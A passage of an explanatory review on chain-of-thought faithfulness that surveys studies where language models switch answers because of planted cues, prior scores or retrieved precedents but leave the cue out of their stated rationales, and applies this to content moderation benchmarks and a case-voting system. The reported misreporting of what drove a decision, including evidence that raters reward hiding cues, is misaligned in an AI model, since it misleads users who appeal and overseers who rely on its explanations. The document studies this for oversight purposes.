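| Qwen, reasoning | 15.4% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 20.2% | 1.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 15.2% | 0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen, ordinary | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |

Reasoning models acknowledged the example far more often than ordinary models, none of which did so more than 2% of the time. But an operator can't predict the number of misreports from the acknowledgment rate alone. The Qwen reasoning model acknowledged the example more often than the ordinary Qwen model, but the example also swayed it more often, so it changed its answer without acknowledging the example on nearly twice as many questions.

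The layout of few-shot examples can also carry a cue. Chua and Evans put a black square beside the correct option in every example, then beside a possibly wrong option in the target question. When the reasoning models switched to the marked option, they acknowledged the squares 17% to 35% of the time. Among the ordinary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest acknowledgment rate, at only 3%. It switched on 43.5% of the questions, more than any other model.

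Among other cues, reasoning models acknowledged a Stanford professor's opinion 47% to 68% of the time when it made them switch answers, but almost never acknowledged a user's "Are you sure?" Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others. If so, a model told to decide by written criteria may be less likely to mention a precedent that influenced it.

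A model might also credit cues that made no difference. The mislabeled example had caused the Gemini reasoning model to switch its answer in 84% of the cases where the model credited it. The professor had caused a switch in only 24% of the cases where the model credited the professor, so most of those acknowledgments were false.

### An incentive to leave the cue out

Developers have usually trained ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans suspected that this scoring teaches models to hide cues. They had no access to the real reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how well each response followed the user's instructions. They compared pairs of responses that gave the same cued answer to the same question, but only one of which credited the cue.

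GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the cue. In the paper's breakdown by model and cue, that response won 65% to 100% of the comparisons, excluding draws. The paper's text gives overall figures of 63% to 71%, which don't fit the breakdown but show the same preference. A rater who sees only the response can't tell that the answer switched, so an honest account of the switch may look like confusion. Some prompts also told the model not to let the cue bias it, which makes admitting the cue's influence look like disobedience. But the preference held for the professor and black-squares cues, where the prompts had no such instruction.

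Choosing the shorter response also favored silence, by 69% to 82%. GPT-4o was only a stand-in, so these results show a plausible incentive, not what happened in any model's training. Developers can also reward acknowledgment directly, and a later section describes the results.

### What counts as an acknowledgment

Published studies differ widely in how often models acknowledge the cues they are given. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same kinds of cue on twelve open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

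Part of the variation in reported rates comes from how acknowledgments are counted. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested," found acknowledgments of the cue in 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when three language models rechecked the answers the search had missed. It was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer.

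The methods disagreed most about cues that state a person's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the search and recheck found an acknowledgment but Claude did not, while the reverse happened in two. In most of the disputed cases, the chain of thought mentioned the opinion without giving it as a reason for the answer. The ranking of the twelve models also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by another.

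The right standard depends on the use. A mention is enough for a forum member who reads "moderators removed similar posts", because they learn that precedents were in view and can ask about them, even if the rationale then rests the removal on the rule alone. Someone checking whether the rationale reports the cause correctly needs the stricter standard. Under either standard, Young's 70% to 83% is not a forecast for precedents, because the cues in those data included no misleading few-shot examples.

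Acknowledgment rates also depend on which text the researcher reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognized, but the gap could also arise because final answers are short and omit most of the thinking. A customer who gets a refusal normally receives only the final answer, so rates measured on chains of thought overstate how often the rationales people see contain acknowledgments.

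### Silence without concealment

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every failure to mention a cue as unfaithfulness. They argue that an explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being wrong. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the responses that switched answers did not mention the cue. They then sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several switched responses mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance for sixteen switched responses was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two.

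The 90% is less reassuring than it looks. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89.

A model that omits the cue from 87% of its rationales could still mention it at least once in sixteen samples nearly 90% of the time, but a customer gets only one rationale. Extra samples hardly helped with black squares, the only cue in the study carried by few-shot examples, so the argument from brevity is weakest for that cue.

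Their stronger point is that a chain of thought can pass on a cue's influence without naming the cue. One response that Chua and Evans print never mentions the professor who chose Hohokam, but it falsely associates the Hohokam with the temple-mound builders and concludes from this that the answer is Hohokam. The false sentence may well have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found such effects with a method that separates the influence that passes through the chain of thought from the influence that doesn't.

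The same could happen in the hot-water refund. DENY labels might lead a model to describe having only ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience, and that description might then lead it to deny the refund. The stated reason would have contributed to the denial, but the rationale would still misreport the decision, because the model would have described the shower differently if the labels had been APPROVE. A guest who read only the stated reason would not suspect that the labels had influenced it.

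A model may also not have treated the cue as a reason. If three identical labels simply make one answer more likely, no step of the reasoning involves them, and leaving them out of the rationale isn't dishonest. The rationale is still inaccurate, because the guest wants to know what the refusal depended on, and it depended on the labels whether or not the model could have reported that.

### Judges that compare two texts

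Applying a policy often calls for judgment, unlike answering exam questions that have right answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to this, asking six somewhat older models to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. The texts were 100 pairs of factual explanations written for a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories. For the explanations, the prompt named correctness and clarity as the standard. Below each pair, the prompt gave invented descriptions of where the texts came from, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950.

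The verdict shift rate measures the descriptions' influence by swapping them while keeping the texts in place. An earlier paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), gives the underlying figures for GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72% of pairs when the first was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped. The verdict shift rate is the difference, 30 points.

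Marioriyad and colleagues define this rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they calculate the net change, so flips toward the newer date cancel out flips away from it. At least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts therefore flipped, and possibly many more.

None of GPT-4o's reasons mentioned the dates. The judges in the earlier paper explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. So for at least 30 pairs, GPT-4o cited quality to explain a choice that depended on a date. This is the same error as citing only rules to explain a verdict that depended on precedents. One could defend the preference, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but GPT-4o could easily have given that reason.

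The later paper's results vary more. In the table, a positive shift means the judge favored the newer date or the educated author. For ethnicity, the sign shows which of two labels the judge favored.

| Judge | Texts | Description | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Date | 29 | 5% |
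| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Explanations | Author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B were about equally sensitive to the date, but only Qwen mentioned it. Qwen stopped mentioning it when the texts were stories, even though the date influenced its choices almost as much. Whether a model acknowledges an influence can therefore depend on the kind of text, so an operator can't measure it once and rely on the result.

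Marioriyad and colleagues counted mentions over all the reasons, not only those for verdicts that flipped, so Qwen's 57% doesn't show how often it mentioned the date when its verdict flipped. The 43% of reasons that omit the date could include nearly all of those for flipped verdicts, or none of them. GPT-4o's result doesn't have this ambiguity because none of its reasons mention the date. A mention is also poor evidence that the thing mentioned had any effect, since Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons while its choices barely changed.

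### Scores and verdicts from earlier rounds

Unlike an invented date, an earlier decision might seem to have authority over a judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

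They repeated the test on messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. GPT-4.1 classified 219 of them with and without a wrong label presented as an earlier result. It classified 167 correctly without the wrong label, and switched to that label on 17 of those when it was included. The wrong label resembles a mislabeled precedent, except that it is attached to the message being classified.

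In the compliance test, an instruction to disregard earlier results cut the switches to 7 of 163. The instruction didn't reduce the effect on numerical scores, though it was tried on only one text. On that text, making GPT-4.1 assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. One text can't support a general conclusion, but this result is a reason not to trust a verdict more just because its rationale addresses every rule.

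In another single-text test, adding the prior-score information raised the probability of GPT-4.1 giving a score that began with 4, rather than 5, from 7% to nearly 100%. Whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9 made hardly any difference. An accurate rationale would therefore have to mention the earlier failing score, but not how low it was. The attempt number may have contributed too, since the experiment never separated it from the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked for a rationale with each score but didn't count how many rationales mentioned the earlier score, so the acknowledgment rate is unknown.

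Some designers want examples to have this kind of influence. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes giving a judge one scored response from the same category to anchor its scale and make its scores more consistent. This purpose makes the influence legitimate, but a rationale that cites only the rubric still omits the example, which helped set the score.

Earlier decisions can also influence a judge even when nobody included them for that purpose. Operators often run many cases through one long conversation to save money. In *AMEL*, a run of mostly yes or mostly no verdicts earlier in the conversation moved later verdicts by about five percentage points on average, across twelve models. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation didn't matter. A moderation model used this way is exposed to precedents that no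 search program selected, and a member who received its rationale would have no reason to ask about them. The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every case.

### Ordinary facts in place of planted cues

Most of these cues are artificial. Real case stores don't mark correct answers with black squares, for example. Models might leave out odd cues like these but still report the ordinary facts that influence their decisions.

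Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for features that influence models' decisions on résumés, loan applications and university applications but that the models rarely mention. Their program asks a language model to propose features that might matter, writes two versions of each file that differ in one feature, and compares a model's decisions on them. It flags features that shift decisions significantly but that the model cites in at most 30% of the decisions that changed. This rule is lenient toward the model, because even dismissing a feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it.

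Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the file gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues print a pair of decisions on applications with identical finances. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash similarly used criterion 3 both to grant and to refuse the hot-water refund.

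This only partly answers the objection. The effects were small, between about 3 and 5 points in hiring. Each version of a file got one response, so some decisions changed by chance, and in those cases a rationale that omits religion is correct. Models also cited many of the features that silently affected other models. For features with a silent effect on at least one model, 83% of the remaining results were excluded because the model being tested cited the feature. Silent influence therefore also occurs without planted cues, but it isn't universal, so an operator has to test the particular model and influence.

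### Retrieved text and newer reasoning models

Delivering precedents through a search tool may affect what the model reports. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. A typical task concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees and includes a cue that reveals which side the user favors. The cue appears either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the text that a tool returns. It can be a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer that preference.

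Among the answers that take the user's side, they count those whose chain of thought contains an explicit decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter rule than a search for mentions. In all fifteen models, such decisions appeared less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B, and they also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference. Of all the answers given with a cue, the share that followed it without an explicit decision was 3 to 21 points higher when the cue came from a tool.

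A retrieved precedent meets both conditions, since it comes from a tool and the model has to infer what it implies for the target. But the figures don't apply directly to precedents, because a user's politics differ from a company's past decisions and models may have learned not to say that they tailor political answers.

The test is also weaker than Chua and Evans's switching condition. Gema and colleagues required only that the model had taken no firm position without the cue, so an answer may agree with the user by coincidence. In that case, the model has no influence from the cue to report. If models attend less to tool returns, a larger share of the agreeing answers will be coincidental, which could explain part of the gap.

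Gema and colleagues added an instruction telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool returns and user messages in seven models and widened it in four others. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed the user's message without saying so, which is not an improvement.

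They also had GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. Given one transcript with a tailored answer and one without, it scored the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the chain of thought raised this rate by one or two points over the final answer alone when the cue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool.

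## Content moderation by written policy, past decisions or both

Yao and colleagues put a written policy in every prompt, while most of the experiments with planted cues had none. Two 2026 studies of content moderation varied the guidance, giving models a platform's rules in some runs and past decisions with little or no rule text in others. One study also collected rationales, while the other had models pick the violated rule from a list. A cited rule is about the shortest reason a platform can give a user.

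### The same posts with rules or with examples

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduced ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The posts come in equal numbers from a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled, unlabeled posts that closely resemble the labeled ones, and posts by verified organizations such as universities and news outlets. The researchers judged every post themselves against Bluesky's label definitions and found 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the labeled posts, 34.6% of the similar unlabeled posts and none of the organizations' posts.

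They then compared two ways of telling a model how to moderate. The instruction-driven way supplies the policy as text. The fullest version is about 3,000 words long and contains a one-sentence definition of each label (such as "rude" or "threat"), Bluesky's community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. The example-driven way keeps the definitions but replaces the guidelines and detailed rules with precedents, which are posts that Bluesky had already moderated, along with their labels.

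The researchers chose the precedents by three methods. Random selection takes ten random posts for each of nine unsafe labels. Prototypical selection turns every post into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each label and takes the ten posts closest to that average, so every target gets the same typical posts. Contextual selection takes the ten posts under each label that most resemble the target, much as a deployed system's search program would. Each method also adds ten safe posts.

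They scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged posts that annotators judged unsafe) and recall *R* (the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged) as

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only about 25 of the random posts were unsafe, and Gemini caught two thirds of them either way, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is roughly one wrongly flagged post.

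Two methods with similar scores can still produce different verdicts on the same posts. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, gave the same label to 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had labeled, whether it had the full policy or typical examples. It flagged another 27 with the examples but left them up with the policy, and the annotators agreed with the policy-based verdict on 22 of the 27. Many contained only mild insults, such as "You're going to hell."

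This comparison is not a swap test because several things changed at once. The runs with examples lacked most of the policy. For open-weight models, the researchers also split each decision into three calls, one per group of labels, and any of the three could flag the post.

### Why similar examples led to over-flagging

Contextual selection, which picks similar examples, did worst. On average, ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe random posts when given typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Posts wrongly called rude made up about half of the extra errors, rising from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Gemini was an exception and flagged fewer than 6% of the random posts whichever examples it had.

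The number of examples per label was the same each time, so the frequency of each answer in the prompt can't explain the increase. Splitting the decision into three calls can't explain it either, since the researchers did that with all three methods. They suggest that similar examples led models to match superficial words or images instead of judging whether the post fitted the category.

The choice of examples in the prompt may have made this worse. For a harmless joke, the prompt included the ten most similar rude posts, the ten most similar threats and so on. Its ten safe examples came from organizations, whose posts seldom look like jokes. The posts that most resembled the joke therefore all had unsafe labels, and a model that copied the nearest label would wrongly flag it. The study did not test reversed labels, which would have shown whether models copied them.

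The labels were also of mixed quality. The annotators judged about one in six of Bluesky's labeled posts to be safe. For six of the nine labels, Bluesky applies the label when a score from Hive, a commercial image classifier, passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Some of the "past decisions" in the prompts therefore came from applying a threshold to a classifier score, without anyone interpreting the policy.

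### A form with room only for policy quotes

The researchers asked for a short explanation and exact policy quotations only after the verdict. The explanation had to name the part of the post that triggered the decision and then state the rule in the policy's own language. Their message also included the instruction "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered."

A model that had copied its label from similar posts could not report this without disobeying the instructions. So if an operator used the same form in a system that retrieves past cases, a low acknowledgment rate would be weak evidence about the model.

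The form is even less suited to posts that stay up. Most posts stay up because no rule applies to them, but the model still had to quote text explaining why the content was allowed, and it could not use the definition of the no-moderation label. No passage in Bluesky's policy permits a photo of someone's lunch, for example, so a model that leaves the photo up has to quote a sentence that played little or no part in the decision.

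None of this caused misreports about precedents in the study itself. The researchers report quotations only for runs with the full policy, whose prompts contained no past decisions for a rationale to omit. In the example-driven runs, the only policy text to quote would have been the label definitions. A model could have flagged "You're going to hell" because of the examples and then accurately quoted the ban on "disrespectful comments." With the full policy, Gemma 4 left that post up.

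An operator could add a field where the model reports past decisions that affected its verdict. The operator would still need to test the entries, since Chua and Evans found that models also cite cues as influences when those cues made no difference.

### What the citations show about causes

The researchers divided the policy into 177 rules and counted how often each model cited each rule when judging the posts that Bluesky had labeled. The share of rules never cited was 50.3% for Gemma 4, 47.5% for both Qwen 3.5 and GPT-5.6, and 46.9% for Gemini 3.5.

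The posts came from nine categories, such as nudity and threats, while the guidelines also cover spam, impersonation, copyright and illegal sales. A careful human moderator would have left many of the same rules uncited, so the missing citations don't show that the models ignored half the policy.

The researchers also compared the models' citations using two statistics. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two models rank the rules identically by how often they cite them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the two models' distributions of citations differ, and is zero when they are identical. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave a post the same label, their citations had a correlation of 0.82 and a divergence of 0.08. When they gave different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58 and the divergence rose to 0.36. The pattern was the same for Gemma 4 and Gemini.

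The models quoted much the same passages when they chose the same label and different passages when they chose different labels, but this does not show that they reached their verdicts through the rules they quoted. Two clerks who drew labels from a hat and then looked up suitable passages would produce the same pattern, even though the rules had no influence on their verdicts, and so would two models that copied labels from precedents.

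The citations are more useful as justifications. One post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma 4 labeled it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence. Qwen 3.5 left it up and quoted the passage that allows provocative political opinions. Someone appealing the first verdict learns which reading of the policy to contest and can find the counterargument in the second rationale. Deciding between the two verdicts is hard, though. Two of the researchers assessed which model's verdict had better policy support, and their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

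An exact quotation may not even come from a rule the platform applies. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. The researchers built the detailed part of the policy largely from Hive's documentation, which Claude Sonnet turned into policy points. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but it means a model could accurately quote a rule that no Bluesky moderator had ever seen.

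One way to test whether a quoted rule mattered is to delete it and rerun the model. The study's closest test compared four versions of the policy, which added or removed the guidelines or the detailed rules as a block. Gemma 4's decision to flag or not flag stayed the same across all four versions for 95% of the random posts, and Qwen 3.5's did for 96%. This stability is unsurprising because most of those posts were plainly harmless.

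Adding the community guidelines led each model to clear another 1% to 2% of the posts, and those posts stayed cleared when the detailed rules were added too. On the labeled posts, the models rarely or never cited most of those guidelines. Text that models seldom cite may therefore change their verdicts, although the few guidelines they do cite could account for the change.

### Picking the violated rule from a list

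In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) separated rules from precedents more cleanly. They tested Jev, the commercial model that Bodner had tested with wrong labels, and Laya, an open-weight alternative. Both are System One models, a name borrowed from the psychology of fast, intuitive judgment. As *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) describes, Jev answers a typed question with a choice, a score or a probability, and never generates text. Laya is small, with 421 million parameters, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), while Jev's architecture and training remain proprietary.

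Neither model can write a rationale, but each can choose which rule a post violates. A platform could cite that rule to the user as the contractual ground that the Digital Services Act requires, and the user would naturally take it as the reason for the removal.

Mazzoni and Failla used two collections of posts for this task. The first is *PluRule*, in which Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) framed moderation of Reddit comments as a multiple-choice problem, on the grounds that human moderators work this way. It covers 1,989 Reddit communities, each with its own rules. Every violating comment is paired with a compliant one from the same discussion, so always answering "No rules broken" scores 50%. The second, HateModerate (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), sorts sentences under Facebook's 41 hate-speech guidelines and adds similar sentences that violate none.

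In the first condition, the model gets the target and the written rules. In the second, it gets the target and the five most similar past cases with their outcomes, instead of the rules. In the third, it gets the target with both the rules and the cases. An answer is exactly right if it names the correct rule for a violation or picks "No rules broken" for a compliant post.

The cleanest comparison is between rules alone and rules plus precedents, because the model chooses from the full list of rules in both conditions and only the precedents are added. The table gives Jev's results.

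| Test | Exactly right, rules only | Exactly right, both | Violations given the right rule, rules only | Violations given the right rule, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Reddit test set, all communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.3% | 43.9% |
| HateModerate | 29.4% | 51.6% | 27.6% | 54.3% |

Before rounding, the precedents raised the exact score by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points, with all three 95% intervals well above zero. For the six large communities, Mazzoni and Failla drew precedents from the same pool as the targets, leaving out each target's own discussion. When they repeated the comparison with precedents from a separate training set, the gains were about as large.

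These figures come from requests that Mazzoni and Failla shortened because Laya accepts less text. With full-length requests and the Facebook rules alone, Jev still scored 28.4%, so shortening doesn't explain its poor score.

These results show that precedents helped, but not whether Jev copied their labels or used them to interpret vague rules.

### The right rule without its text

In another HateModerate condition, Mazzoni and Failla showed Jev five past cases with their outcomes but replaced each policy name with its own arbitrary code. Jev could see which sentences shared a code but saw no policy names or descriptions, so it could not have drawn its answers from policy wording in the prompt. It was exactly right 52.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% when it chose from the written list.

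Much of that difference has nothing to do with naming policies. About 59% of the test sentences violate a policy. Among those, Jev picked the right one 40.7% of the time from coded precedents and 27.6% of the time from the written list. This contributes

0.59 × (40.7 − 27.6) = 7.7 points

to the 23-point difference. The other 15 points come from harmless sentences, which Jev flagged far too often when it had only the written list. In the comparison with the full list fixed, the balance is the other way round, and about 16 of the 22 points come from naming the right policy.

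Still, Jev gave the correct code for two in five violations without seeing any of the policy's text. A program could translate the code into a policy name and notify the user that the sentence breaks Facebook's rule against comparing people to filth. That notice would correctly justify the decision but misreport what the model used. A correct rule citation is therefore not evidence that the model used the rule's text.

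Mazzoni and Failla also restored the readable policy names on the same five precedents. Jev then named the right policy for slightly more of the violations, but the exact score fell by 1.6 points, to 50.9%.

They also added the written policies to the precedents while keeping the same answers available. Jev named the right policy for 44.1% of violations with or without the policy text. Laya's scores were identical in the two conditions on all four reported measures, so shortening the requests may have removed most of the difference between them. But with full-length requests, adding the text still raised Jev's rate only from 44.4% to 44.8%. It also made Jev flag more harmless sentences, and the exact score fell from 51.6% to 45.9%.

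So on this dataset, the policy's text contributed little to the choice of policy once Jev was given similar cases. Jev can still use rules. It picked the right policy for 27.6% of violations, far better than guessing among 41 policies and a "No rules broken" option. In the six Reddit communities, adding the rules to the precedents raised the share of violations given the right rule from 63.9% to 66.0%.

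HateModerate is also unusually favorable to precedents because of how Zheng and colleagues built it. They assigned each guideline to an annotator, who searched existing datasets for matching sentences, often by keyword. For the guideline on filth, for example, the annotator searched for "filth" or "dirt." Where they found too few sentences, they had GPT-3 write more from the guideline. Sentences under one guideline therefore tend to share vocabulary, and the nearest precedents are likely to carry the right code. A company's records would be less consistent. A simple vote among the five precedents might have done nearly as well as Jev, but Mazzoni and Failla didn't include that condition.

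### Fewer answers to choose from

The comparison between coded precedents and the written list is also flawed because Jev had fewer answers to choose from with precedents. It chose from 42 answers with the written list, but with precedents alone it could choose only "No rules broken" or a policy from the five retrieved cases, which leaves at most six answers and often fewer. Removing wrong options raises a score even if the model learns nothing from the cases.

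A smaller set can also exclude the correct answer. Jev could not name the right rule when it was missing from the five precedents. On the Reddit test set, the precedents included the right rule for 51.6% of civility violations but only 16.7% of violations of rules against posting private information.

This explains why Jev scored higher on that test set with precedents alone (58.3%) than with rules and precedents together (53.6%), even though it named the right rule for fewer violations (26.5% compared with 43.9%). With precedents alone, it answered "No rules broken" more often, which was correct for 90.0% of compliant comments. The overall score makes the written rules seem harmful, but a community that wants its rules enforced would prefer the system that uses both.

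One could separate the two effects by giving the model the text of only the retrieved rules, without the cases. Mazzoni and Failla didn't run that condition, so they treat the comparison that holds the full list fixed as the better estimate of what precedents contribute.

In about 9% of decisions in the separate test on the six communities, the search results alone determined the outcome. None of the retrieved cases was a violation, so "No rules broken" was the only answer left and the program never called the model. A person whose complaint was rejected this way might assume that the comment had been checked against the rules.

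### How many correct citations needed the precedents

The lower-bound formula used for refund approvals also works for rule citations, because Jev judged the same posts with and without precedents. On HateModerate, it named the right policy for 54.3% of violations when it had both rules and precedents and for 27.6% when it had only the rules. The share of those correct citations that needed the precedents is at least

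(54.3 − 27.6) / 54.3 = 49%.

The share is at least 40% in the six Reddit communities and at least 20% on the full Reddit test set. In all of these cases, Jev would have named another rule or none without the precedents, yet the rule it did name would look like a complete reason on its own.

At least some of these citations do not misreport the removal itself. Jev flagged 98.2% of HateModerate's violating sentences with the rules alone and 96.5% with precedents added, so nearly all of them would have been removed without the precedents. The precedents mostly changed which policy Jev named, which still matters to a user who appeals because the appeal will be about that policy. In the six Reddit communities, precedents also affected removals, raising the share of violating comments that Jev flagged from 60.4% to 74.4%. At least 19% of the correct removals made with precedents therefore needed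 them.

Neither study can show how often a written rationale would have disclosed this, because Jev and Laya produce no rationales and those reported for ModerationBench come from prompts without precedents. An operator using Jev could attach the five retrieved cases to every notice, since the search program records them. Users would then know which cases were retrieved, but not whether those cases affected the decision.

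### Similar precedents that improved moderation

Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on ModerationBench, where the original study had found that similar examples roughly doubled the rate of wrong flags. They used 3,689 of the posts, replaced images with written descriptions and asked Jev only whether each post was safe, without giving it a written policy. Adding the five most similar cases raised Jev's accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe post above a random safe one, rose from 0.893 to 0.936. The reported precision and recall imply that Jev wrongly flagged about 11% of safe posts without the similar cases and 12% with them.

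How the studies selected past cases probably explains much of the disagreement. The original study retrieved ten cases for every unsafe label, so even a harmless post was paired with dozens of unsafe ones. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the five nearest cases whatever their labels, so a harmless post was usually paired with harmless ones. Their labels also came from the annotators rather than from Bluesky's service. But the two studies also used different models and inputs, and nobody has directly compared the selection methods.

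The benchmark's construction may have helped too. A quarter of its posts come from organizations, and all of these are safe. They resemble one another, so their neighbors' labels often match the correct label. This would happen less often in a live feed.

### Laya's weaker results

Precedents didn't reliably help Laya. Adding them to the full list of rules lowered its exact score by 1.4 points in the six Reddit communities and raised it by 1.4 points on the full Reddit test set. In the six communities, it named the right rule for only 1.6% of violations with rules alone and 5.4% with rules and precedents. On HateModerate, precedents raised its exact score from 6.2% to 15.5%, but the starting score was low because Laya had flagged every sentence, including harmless ones, with rules alone.

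Other evidence suggests that Laya responds to how material is arranged. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had it choose the better of two responses, with each pair shown in both orders. On 1,037 of 1,500 pairs, one version of Laya picked whichever response came second both times. Such a model may react to precedents as extra text in the request, regardless of their content.

Precedents can influence verdicts even when the results are poor. Mazzoni and Failla had Laya classify posts from another dataset, HateXplain, as offensive or not. It flagged 60.8% of them without precedents and 97.4% with five similar cases, so precedents changed at least 36% of verdicts. Its AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Yet its F1 score rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, because flagging almost everything catches almost every offensive post, so an operator who tracked only F1 would have concluded that the precedents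 were helping.

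## Case-based systems in which past cases decide the verdict

In the experiments so far, a model received the precedents and then reached a verdict by a process that nobody could inspect, so researchers had to change the labels to test their effect. *Case as Judge*, a paper by researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describes CaseLaw, a moderation framework that counts the labels of similar past cases and returns the most common one. No language model makes a decision after the search, so the past cases certainly cause the verdict, and anyone with access to the records can work out which ones.

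### From a post to a count of labels

CaseLaw first converts the post into a standard form. A model called NoteCap, trained on 100,000 annotated posts, copies the six to eight passages that seem most relevant to moderation. It adds a summary of the main claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression. In one of the paper's examples, the writer says a man slapped her during an argument in a car, and asks whether all men are like this. NoteCap keeps her sentences and labels the post as a complaint about marriage and family, with domestic violence as the subtopic.

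A second program turns this record into a vector, which is a list of numbers. CaseLaw has a vector for each of its 40,000 stored cases and retrieves the 16 cases whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the new post's vector. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

A retrieved case counts only if its similarity to the new post meets a threshold stored with that case. The researchers set each threshold by testing different values on a separate set of posts and measuring the share of violations caught and the share of safe posts wrongly flagged. A past post that was hostile only by insinuation gets a high threshold, because many harmless posts broadly resemble it.

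Every case that passes its threshold adds one vote for its label, whether it passed narrowly or easily. If two labels tie, the winner is the one whose voting cases are more similar to the post on average. If the averages are also equal, or if no case passes its threshold, a human moderator decides.

### A vote among five cases

Suppose that CaseLaw retrieved only five cases for a post, with these invented values:

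| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.85 | High risk | Yes |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | High risk | No |
| C | 0.86 | 0.80 | Safe | Yes |
| D | 0.84 | 0.82 | Safe | Yes |
| E | 0.83 | 0.85 | High risk | No |

The verdict is "safe" by two votes to one, even though three of the five cases, including the most similar one, are labeled high risk. An explanation that showed only the closest match would therefore cite a case whose label contradicts the verdict.

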